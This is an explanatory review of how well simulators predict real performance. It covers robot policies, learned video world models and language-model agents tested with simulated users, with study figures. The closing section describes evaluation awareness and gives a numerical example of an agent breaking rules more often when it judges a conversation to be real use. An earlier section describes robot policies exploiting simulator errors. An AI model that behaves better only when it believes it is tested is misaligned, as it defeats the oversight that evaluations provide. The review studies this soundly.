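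That order is plausible, but at an earlier layer the unaltered simulated images scored higher than the more realistic ones (0.916 versus 0.890). Park and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layer having learned less about lanes, an explanation they could give only after seeing the result. A histogram also discards position, so a network that attends to the sky can produce the same histogram as one that attends to the lane. The study did not test whether the similarity scores predicted driving performance. The group had previously found that the more realistic images made simulated driving more like real driving, which agrees with the scores from the later layers, but two sets of simulated images are too few to validate a measure.

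*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) compared 13 existing image-quality measures with a network's errors. The comparison used 1,064 pairs of real and simulated images for detecting vehicles and 197 pairs for steering a small car. Two kinds of neural network, CycleGAN and pix2pix, made the simulated images more realistic.

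The measures that compare individual images gave inconsistent results, with correlations no stronger than about 0.45 in either direction. One common measure scores how closely two images match pixel by pixel. A closer match was associated with smaller errors for steering with CycleGAN images (correlations of −0.33 to −0.45), but with larger errors for detecting vehicles in pix2pix images (0.30 to 0.35). A developer who chose images by this measure could therefore have made the vehicle detector's results less realistic.

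Lambertenghi and Stocco did better with a measure that compares only what matters for the task, either the vehicles or the road. Its correlation with the network's error had the right sign for both tasks and every version of the images, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in error. They also calculated an *attention error*, the mismatch between where the network attended and where the vehicles or lanes were. For vehicle detection, images that reproduced the vehicles worse tended to have slightly lower attention error. They treated attention error as an outcome and did not test whether it predicts how a car drives. All the tests used single images, so a good score would still need a closed-loop check.

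The closest comparison with real driving is in *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Buitenweg trained small-car policies in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and ran them on a Duckiebot, a small robot that drives around a model town. He then fed the same recorded video to these policies and to a policy trained in a simulated copy of the model town. He compared their responses layer by layer using *centered kernel alignment*, which measures how similar the patterns of response are, even if two networks arrange them differently.

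The early layers responded similarly whether or not training had included varied weather, and the largest differences were in the final layers, which turn visual features into steering. Of two policies with otherwise identical settings, the one trained with varied weather completed 80% of its ten trials on the real track, and the other only 30%. Buitenweg concludes that similar features alone are not a reliable sign of transfer. The evidence consists of a few heatmaps, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that similar features do not guarantee similar driving.

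Running the policies in the plain simulated copy of the track predicted real performance better. The SRCC was 0.80 for policies that used colour images, 0.41 for greyscale and 0.89 for images divided into road, markings and background. The 0.89 could easily change, since it comes from four policies, three of which completed exactly 50% of their real trials.

Similar internal responses to simulated and real inputs may not be desirable. *Physical AI* reports that in the pushing study by Wei and colleagues, the best policies, which had learned from both simulated and real data, could tell the two kinds of input apart, and a modest visual difference helped. Lei and colleagues (2026) suggest that a policy benefits from sharing some knowledge between simulation and reality while still recognising which dynamics apply. A tester who required identical features might therefore reject a policy because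 of a difference that helps it work.

### Swapping parts of an image

Internal comparisons are more useful when they lead to an experiment. *SIM2REALVIZ* (Jaunet, Bono and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for examining a robot that estimates its position and direction from a colour and depth image. The robot's network learned from 60,000 images of a simulated office built from a scan of a real one. The tool replaces one patch of a real image at a time with the matching simulated patch and records whether the position estimate improves. If it does, that patch contains a difference between simulation and reality that affects the estimate. Replacing only the colour or only the depth shows which of the two is responsible.

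The tool can also alter whole images. One network wrongly placed many real images from the right half of the office in the left half. Making the images 15% brighter moved many of the estimates to the correct side, although overall performance improved by only 1.5%. This is good evidence that brightness contributed to the error but was not the main cause.

In another case, heatmaps of the differences between real and simulated features highlighted a bicycle that was in the scan but no longer in the office, and a badly rendered fire extinguisher. Jaunet and colleagues removed both from the simulator and trained a new network, and the heatmap became more even. They describe the robot's position estimates as more robust, but for this change they show only the new heatmap, not the position error. The tool always rescales its heatmaps, so removing the strongest spots would tend to make the rest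 look more even whether or not the estimates improved. For a tester, the patch replacement is more convincing because it measures a change in the network's output.

### Predicting transfer from recorded trajectories

A different approach is to ask whether real movements would look surprising to a network that has seen only the simulator. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, developed such a measure for a robot hand that turns a block or a Rubik's cube. It works in three steps:

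1. Train a policy in simulation and, on the same simulated data, train a second network to predict how the state will change after each action.
2. Record a fixed set of real trajectories, which can come from an older and worse policy.
3. Calculate how much probability the second network gave to each change that really occurred.

If $f$ is the predicted probability, $s_t$ the state, $a_t$ the action, $\Delta s_t$ the real change and $M$ the number of recorded steps, the *transfer metric* is

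$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\log f(\Delta s_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A lower value means that the network's predictions were closer to what happened in reality. The researchers used about 500 real trajectories for the block, and could then score a new policy without running it on the hand.

They first used nine other simulators in place of reality, with different physical values and with added effects such as backlash and delay. The metric and the policy's performance lay almost exactly on a straight line. The paper reports this as an $R^2$ of −0.99, which is presumably the correlation, since $R^2$ for a best-fit line can't be negative. For the real hand, it tests eight policies from three training runs, with 20 episodes each:

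| Training run | Days of training | Transfer metric | Average successful rotations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

The correlation across the eight policies is −0.92, but it weakens to −0.77 without the two least trained. In the third run, the metric correctly predicted that the last policy would perform worse than the one before it, though a drop of that size could easily be chance. The metric was still more informative than training time or the variety of simulated conditions, both of which kept increasing after real performance had levelled off.

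The metric is much less useful for comparing policies from different sources. Zhang and colleagues also scored some existing policies on the same recordings. One scored 59.4 and averaged 30.7 rotations, while the policy in the table with the same score averaged 3.95. Another scored better, at 55.4, but completed only 17.3 rotations. The values also depend on the training algorithm, because the researchers used different prediction networks for different algorithms. A buyer therefore could not use the metric to compare two suppliers, though a developer could use it to decide when to stop a training run.

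The metric can show that something about the robot has changed. The researchers ran one Rubik's cube policy on hands with different sensors and amounts of wear, and the average number of rotations ranged from 4.3 to 20.3. The metric ranked these set-ups correctly, but it scored recordings of the runs themselves, so it did not predict the results in advance. A single average score also cannot identify the cause. To look for it, a team could check which joints' movements the network predicted worst, and when, then replay those moments in the simulator.

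### Policies that exploit the simulator

How much harm a simulator's errors do also depends on how the developers chose the policy. Training favours behaviour that scores well in simulation, and the simulator's errors make some behaviours score better than they should. For example, the navigation models in Habitat learned to slide along walls.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows that this problem arises even if a simulator's errors average to zero. Suppose ten policies would each succeed 70% of the time in reality, and each simulated score is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low. The chance that all ten scores are too low is less than one in a thousand, so a team that picks the policy with the highest score will almost always pick one that scored 80%, ten points above its real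 success rate.

In general, write $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the score of policy $\theta$ in a world with physical values $\xi$, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ for its average score in $n$ randomly drawn simulators. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

The left-hand term is the winner's average score in the simulators used to select it. The other term is the truly best policy's score over all possible worlds. The winner must score at least as well in the chosen simulators as the truly best policy, whose average simulated score equals its true score. The bias therefore cannot be negative, and it shrinks as the team uses more simulators.

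Muratore and colleagues use this in a training method called SPOTA, which trains a candidate policy in one set of randomly varied simulators, then trains several reference policies, each in a fresh set. If the references do much better than the candidate in those fresh simulators, the candidate depends too heavily on the simulators it was trained in. SPOTA then repeats the process with more simulators until the difference is small with high confidence.

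The tests used two real machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball in the centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but in reality they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained in varied simulators mostly succeeded. These included policies from another method that lacks SPOTA's stopping rule, so the trials are stronger evidence for varying the simulator than for SPOTA's estimate of the bias. The trials also don't show how much of the failure came from policies exploiting the simulator's errors and how much from wrong physical values.

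The proof assumes that the real world is one of the worlds the simulators could have represented. If the real drawer has a detent but none of the simulated ones do, averaging over a thousand simulated drawers will not reveal the mismatch. The bias also holds only on average, so a simulator that is harder than reality can still underestimate the winner's real performance.

After training, a team that picks the best of 20 checkpoints by simulated score should not report that score as its result, because selection tends to inflate it. Running the chosen checkpoint in new simulated scenes removes the part of the overestimate that came from scenes that happened to suit it. New scenes don't remove errors that the simulator repeats in every scene, so the chosen checkpoint also needs real trials, even if the team has already tested other checkpoints on the robot.

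A team can also look for two signs of exploitation. The simulated score keeps rising during training while the real score falls, or a tiny change in one physical value ruins a policy that had seemed excellent. The robot that presses a box just hard enough to hold it would show the second sign.

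## Testing robots inside learned video simulators

A *world model* is a neural network that has learned from video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. It needs only a photograph of the scene, whereas a conventional simulator needs a model of every object. It can also attempt things that are hard to simulate conventionally, such as folding cloth or pouring fries out of a box. However, engineers can't replace a wrong friction value as they can in a conventional simulator, because whatever the world model has learned about friction is spread across a billion or more parameters.

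### How the test works

The test runs in a loop:

1. Someone gives the world model a real image from the robot's cameras and the robot's starting position.
2. The policy receives the image and an instruction, and chooses a short series of movements.
3. The world model generates the frames that those movements would produce.
4. The policy receives the latest generated frame and chooses again, until time runs out.
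5. A person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task.

Errors can enter at every step. The first image doesn't show how heavy an object is or what lies behind it. The software also has to track the arm's position, which *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does by adding up the joint velocities that the policy commands. The recorded position is therefore always where the commands would take the arm, even if a real arm would have hit the table and stopped.

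The generated frames go wrong mostly when the robot touches something. Jeon and colleagues found that objects usually look stable until then, but may break up or change shape afterwards. Errors also build up because each frame becomes the basis for the next. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several video models for 40 seconds and compared the frames with real recordings. For one general-purpose model, the squared pixel error was about five times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. For another model, to which they had added a memory of the first frame and of earlier stretches of video, the error was only about 1.75 times as large.

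A video simulator can produce a steady picture without providing a useful test. Ma and colleagues compared automatic video scores with people's ratings of how well each world model reproduced real outcomes. The score for background consistency correlated negatively with those ratings (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly consistent background.

### Errors in the judging

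Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 5. When they checked about 100 videos by hand, its scores averaged about one point higher than a person's. It gave a 5 to some videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

A lenient judge inflates the scores of weak policies most. If it passes one failed video in ten and makes no other mistakes, a policy that succeeds in 20% of its videos scores 28%, while one that succeeds in 90% scores 91%. The ranking stays the same, but both success rates are too high and the gap between the policies shrinks from 70 to 63 percentage points.

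In RoboWorld, a video scores 3 if the world model breaks down just as the robot touches the right object, and 4 if the robot handles the object without finishing the task. This avoids blaming the policy for the simulator's faults. But the average score is not a success rate, because a policy that always reaches for the right object and never finishes the task can still score well.

Ma and colleagues instead trained a judge on people's ratings, using a four-level scale. It gave the same rating as people to 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one level on 99.2%. But a judge that is one level off may have misjudged whether the video reached the same outcome as the real run, which is what the test is for. A 2 means that the video reached the same outcome but looked poor, and a 1 means that it looked good but reached the wrong outcome.

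People can decide the cases on which AI judges disagree. In *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges agreed on 90.1% of videos, and an expert decided the rest. In a random sample of the videos on which the judges agreed, people reached the same verdict as the judges 97% of the time.

### Agreement with physical robots

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 physical trials. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were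 too low.

The team then used an image editor to change the starting scenes, and recreated them physically. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would lower the success rate most and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though four kinds of change give very few data points. The world model was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

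Choromanski and colleagues also searched edited scenes for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both behaviours recurred when the team staged the scenes with real props. This shows that a world model can reveal real hazards without endangering anyone, but the study does not report rates of false alarms or missed hazards.

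RoboWorld covers a wider range of policies and scenes. Jeon and colleagues took eight publicly available policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots, and started each generated episode from the first images of a real one. They produced 4,186 30-second videos, about 35 hours of robot time, in 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

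With eight policies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.94 to above 0.99, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The choice of score matters more, since the correlation fell to 0.901, with an interval from about 0.54 to 0.98, when the judge gave only a pass or fail. With the six-level scale but Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o, it was 0.944. The world model had trained on the type of robot and camera arrangement that RoboArena uses, so the result doesn't show how well it would rank policies on another robot.

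RoboWorld also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, an operating room and a spacecraft, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, so this test shows only that the new scenery hardly changed the world model's ranking of the policies. That stability would be a fault if real mines affected some policies more than others.

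### When a missed grasp becomes a success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain many examples of a gripper closing and an object rising, but few of a gripper closing on nothing. A world model trained on them may therefore show the object rising even after a missed grasp.

Ma and colleagues found this optimistic bias by comparing generated results with physical robots on four tasks, which included putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. World models entered in a public challenge often overestimated success, two of them in particular. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates. (Its advertised 14.9% improvement over a rival is something else, an average of six video scores such as image quality and the accuracy of the arm's path. The 324,000 rollouts in the study are also short segments, of which 20 to 30 make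 up one complete run.)

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, give the clearest count of these errors. They ran four VLA policies on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, which gave 96 successes and 144 failures. They then fed the recorded actions to two world models, their own DreamTrue and an earlier one called Ctrl-World, and had people judge the videos without knowing which model had made them:

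| World model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Predicted success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 45.4% |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 40.4% |

The success rate in RoboTwin was 40%, so Ctrl-World's overall bias was only about five points. But 24% of the runs that Ctrl-World showed succeeding had failed in RoboTwin, compared with 12% for DreamTrue. These are rates of false confidence, with RoboTwin standing in for reality. The test was also open-loop, since it replayed fixed actions.

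DreamTrue aims to reduce the bias without filming more failures. It alters recorded movements so that the gripper ends up somewhere else, often missing the object, and uses the world model to generate several videos of each altered movement. There is no real video of the altered movement for comparison, but some faults are visible without one, such as an object rising without support. A second model, trained on 31,600 videos that included human-labelled faults, scores the generated videos, and reinforcement learning then trains the world model to favour videos with fewer faults.

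In a separate test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos in which people saw a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%. The share for GE-Sim 2.0, a rival world model, was 7.5%, or two more videos. The method can correct only visible faults, so it can't correct a video that shows a convincing firm grasp when the real cup would slip out of the gripper. Li and colleagues left the earlier version of DreamTrue out of the comparison with Ctrl-World, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 26 false successes to 12 came from this training. DreamTrue had learned partly from RoboTwin data, which may have helped too.

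GigaWorld-1 instead trains on policies' failed runs as well as demonstrations, and it receives the planned arm positions as a map aligned with the image. In a smaller version of the model, using this map raised a score for following the correct path from 0.16 to 0.35. A model that follows the commands closely is probably less likely to substitute the successful movement most common in its training data, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how much each change reduced the tendency to overpredict success.

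### Whether the simulated failures are the right ones

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still show the wrong failures. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models for this problem: Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, BWM, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World and DW05. They compared the models' output with reference runs in two conventional simulators, RoboTwin (20 tasks, five policies) and LIBERO (ten tasks, three policies), and on a real G1 humanoid. Each policy had 50 reference runs per task. Each generated run started from the same image and robot position as one of the reference runs, and the policy then reacted to the generated frames.

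The first test concerns the *reason* for failure. Experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. Let $f_{\text{ref}}(c)$ and $f_{\text{wm}}(c)$ be the shares of all runs that fail for reason $c$ in the reference and in the world model. The *type frequency error* is

$$\text{TFE}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|f_{\text{ref}}(c)-f_{\text{wm}}(c)\big|$$

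Suppose a policy makes planning errors in 10% of reference runs and execution errors in 30%, and the world model reverses the two rates. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the error is 20 percentage points.

The second test identifies the *stage* at which the task went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The *stage frequency error* adds up the differences over all stages without halving them, so it can range from 0 to 2. In one task, a robot running a policy called FastWAM had to line up blocks by size. In the reference runs, 66% failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing a block. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, and the error over all eight stages was 1.12. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping. BWM matched the 66% for grasping and had a total error of 0.28.

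For both tests, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether policies with more failures of a given kind in the reference had more of them in the world model. They calculated Pearson correlations across policies within each task, then averaged them.

In the third test, the researchers looked for the boundary between success and failure. They moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. In each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured both conditions in each pair again with new runs, because choosing pairs for a large difference tends to exaggerate it.

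Let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wm}}$ be the changes in success rate between the two conditions in the reference evaluation and the world model. *Order accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the two changes have the same sign. *Gap error* is the average of $|\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_{\text{wm}}|$. If success really falls by 50 points and the world model predicts a fall of 10, the direction is right but the gap error for that pair is 40 points.

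The RoboTwin results are below. The last column compares two runs of RoboTwin itself, and their agreement is about the best any world model could achieve.

| Measure | Best world model | Worst world model | RoboTwin repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.597 | −0.307 | 0.942 |
| Type frequency error | 0.159 | 0.335 | 0.061 |
| Correlation of failure types | 0.402 | −0.102 | 0.814 |
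| Stage frequency error | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.094 |
| Correlation of failure stages | 0.095 | −0.123 | 0.903 |
| Order accuracy, position | 0.685 | 0.491 | 1.000 |
| Order accuracy, orientation | 0.590 | 0.256 | 0.950 |
| Order accuracy, size | 0.758 | 0.288 | 1.000 |

The world models' estimates of how often each failure type occurs were off by 15.9 to 33.5 points on average. DW05 tracked success rates best, with a correlation of 0.597, but its correlation for failure stages was only 0.052, so it was not a useful guide to where policies fail.

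The boundary results are the most worrying for safety. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model underestimated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Some underestimation is inevitable in this test, since the researchers chose pairs with large changes and no model can overestimate a change of 100 points. But the gap errors of 46 to 72 points, compared with at most 2 when RoboTwin was repeated, are too large for this to explain fully.

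Some errors were pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, DreamDojo showed the robot failing its first grasp in at least 98% of runs, when the true figure was between 18% and 36%. A world model that predicts failure in every run also misses boundaries, because it predicts 0% success on both sides. Order accuracy on LIBERO never exceeded 17.5%.

WorldFailBench's best success-rate correlation, 0.597, is much lower than RoboWorld's 0.989, but the two studies differ in ways that may explain the gap. They test different world models, and RoboWorld gives policies three camera views while WorldFailBench gives them one. RoboWorld also gives credit for partial progress and averages each policy's score over a wide range of tasks, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel out. WorldFailBench compares success rates within one task at a time. A world model could therefore identify the best policy overall but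 be unreliable for choosing the best policy for a single task, such as hanging up a mug.

### Results on a real humanoid

Zhang and colleagues also had a real G1 sweep up rubbish and put clothes in a basket. Four versions of its policy each attempted both tasks 50 times. Their success rates ranged from 28% to 65% for sweeping and from 28% to 78% for the clothes. They compared six world models with these runs, leaving out BWM.

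The failure-type errors were smaller than on RoboTwin, with averages ranging from 9 points for GE-Sim and A2World to 24 for Cosmos. The researchers didn't repeat the real runs to measure chance variation, but repeating the RoboTwin runs gave an error of 6 points, so the two best results may be close to the limit of what can be measured with 50 runs. Errors in the failure stage were larger, ranging from 0.34 for A2World to 0.83 for Cosmos.

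No world model was reliable on both tasks. A2World had the best correlation for failure types on sweeping, at 0.51, and the worst on clothes, at −0.21. These correlations are fragile because they come from only four policy versions, and they give a developer little reason to assume that a world model useful for diagnosing failures on one task will be useful on another. The study did not run the boundary test on the real robot.

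### Which claims the evidence supports

The studies differ in what they treat as the truth:

| Study | Reference | How the policy acted | Who judged the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Physical robots | Reacted to generated images | People |
| Jeon and colleagues | Physical robots | Reacted to generated images | GPT-4o |
| Ma and colleagues | Physical robots | Reacted to generated images | A judge trained on human ratings |
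| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator | Replayed recorded actions | People |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two simulators and a physical G1 | Reacted to generated images | Two AI models and experts |

A world model that copied RoboTwin perfectly would also copy RoboTwin's mistakes.

The best-supported kind of conclusion from a learned video simulator is that one policy is better than another, and both main studies behind it used physical robots. It holds for overall ability across many scenes, when the robot and cameras are like those in the training data. It is much less secure for a single task or for two good policies that are nearly equal. In an earlier comparison with PolaRiS, a different world model ranked the policies poorly, so a team should check its own world model against a few policies whose real performance it knows.

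World models alone cannot yet support a claim about a policy's success rate. The Veo simulator's success rates were too low and those from the challenge models were often too high, so no standard adjustment would fix both. A team could correct the estimate with paired real trials, as with any other imperfect simulator.

A generated failure is a good reason to try the same scene on a real robot, as the hand and laptop examples show. Until someone does, the failure is only a possibility, and its apparent cause may be wrong. A generated success is weaker evidence, because the optimistic bias makes some failures look like successes.

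These studies don't support the claim that a robot will stay within a safety limit. Video doesn't show force, so a gripper resting on a hand can look the same as one crushing it. A safety case also depends on knowing how far conditions can change before the robot fails, and the world models did worst in tests at those boundaries.

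## Software agents tested with simulated users and environments

Developers also use simulation to test language-model agents that issue refunds or write code. They give the agent mock websites, a closed-off network or a copy of a company's database, and a second language model often plays the customer. Engineers can copy a database exactly, unlike a warehouse floor, but a customer is much harder to copy.

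### Four parts of the gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose that developers of language-model agents adopt the roboticists' vocabulary. They define the gap as the simulated score minus the real one and sort its causes into four groups:

- *Observation*: a customer writes in Chinese. The agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a field in Chinese when the software accepts only English.
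- *Action*: the test offers a few clearly different tools, while a real company has several that overlap or share a name.
- *Transition*: every tool call in the test works at once, while a real one may time out or return half the data.
- *Reward*: the test counts only finished tasks, while the company also pays for each call and the customer has to wait.

Liu and colleagues give figures only for the observation example, and these come from an earlier study of five models. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5 made the second-most errors of the five in English but the fewest in Chinese, so a company with Chinese customers that tested only in English would have been misled about which model to choose.

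A simulated customer can cause several of these gaps at once. The agent observes the customer's messages, the environment responds to the agent through the customer's replies, and in some tests the customer also rates the agent.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer and is given written instructions, such as to return part of an order. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state.

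Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the agent, the 165 tasks and the scoring the same but hired 451 people to play the customer, collecting three conversations per task. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

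The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. Success rates were lower with four models trained specially to imitate people than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' failure to follow the instructions.

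A simulated customer that communicates more like a person does not necessarily produce a more accurate success rate. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and real customers to get what they call *calibration error*. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points by which groups of people differed from one another. But it scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity of communication style, while people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

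The scoring is also a problem. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successes, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Neither the benchmark's scores nor people's judgments are fully reliable, because the benchmark can't distinguish a correct refusal from a finished task, and a customer who is told that a refund is on its way can't check whether it was recorded in the database.

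Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a larger difference between real and simulated users. They gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three 2024 models. People using any of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while simulated patients consulting the same models did so in 60.7%. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed.

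Simulated patients also hardly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When the task was to choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance, people scored only two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. When the task was to name conditions, there was no relationship between the scores. The models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but tests with a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom would not show whether they do.

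### Whom the simulation fits worst

Average success rates can hide errors that depend on the task and the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. With simulated customers, the agent always succeeded at the easiest level and never at the hardest, and its average success rate was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on the hardest tasks, where its simulated rate was 0%, and in 39% at a level where its simulated rate was 60%.

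Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times in simulation, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The selection method does not explain the overestimate at the 60% level, though three tasks are too few to support firm conclusions about similar tasks.

The researchers recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country:

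| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

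The difference in success between the two American dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was nearly 19 points. A test with one standard simulated customer can't detect this difference, because it gives the same score whoever the real customers are.

The differences between countries are less certain. With forty people doing four tasks each, there are about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of roughly seven points by chance.

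The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could report a nine-point improvement without changing the agent.

### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or document writing, then had GPT-4o play the users. Giving GPT-4o a profile of each person's knowledge and writing style raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. As in the study of visual representations, the correlation pools different tasks and so partly reflects which tasks were harder.

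The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce. If an assistant annoyed someone, the profile might describe that person as critical, and the simulated user would then be critical of every assistant. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately created this fault and found that it made the ranking of agents less accurate.

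They also tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and logos. For each simulator, they ranked nine agents by simulated users' satisfaction and compared the ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ* (unrelated to the benchmark), the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best simulator, Dou and colleagues', scored 0.67, misordering 6 of the 36 pairs. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced real users' habits more closely but scored 0.44, misordering 10 pairs. A random ranking would score at least 0.44 about 6% of the time. The same AI model judged satisfaction in the real and simulated sessions, so any bias it has towards an agent could make the agreement look better than it is.

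A simulated user can be believable and still distort a ranking of agents. In one example, a real user had asked for a video channel's name, logo, banner and description. In the simulation, one agent delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both packages "perfect".

Tests of realism can miss this kind of fault. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result does not show whether the simulated users noticed broken code. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues secretly instructed a simulated user to favour one agent, none of the three existing sets of realism measures they tried detected it. Their own set detected all ten faults they planted, but they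 had designed both the set and the faults.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent can reason that a simulated customer isn't real and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. A robot policy usually can't conclude that a simulated pedestrian doesn't matter, although it may respond badly to simulated images.

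*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Part of the signal was an artefact, because how test-like a real transcript looked depended partly on which model had written it. The study asked the models directly, so it measures whether they can recognise a test, not whether they think about it unprompted.

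Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, it will break the rule in 1.8% of test conversations and 4.6% of real ones.

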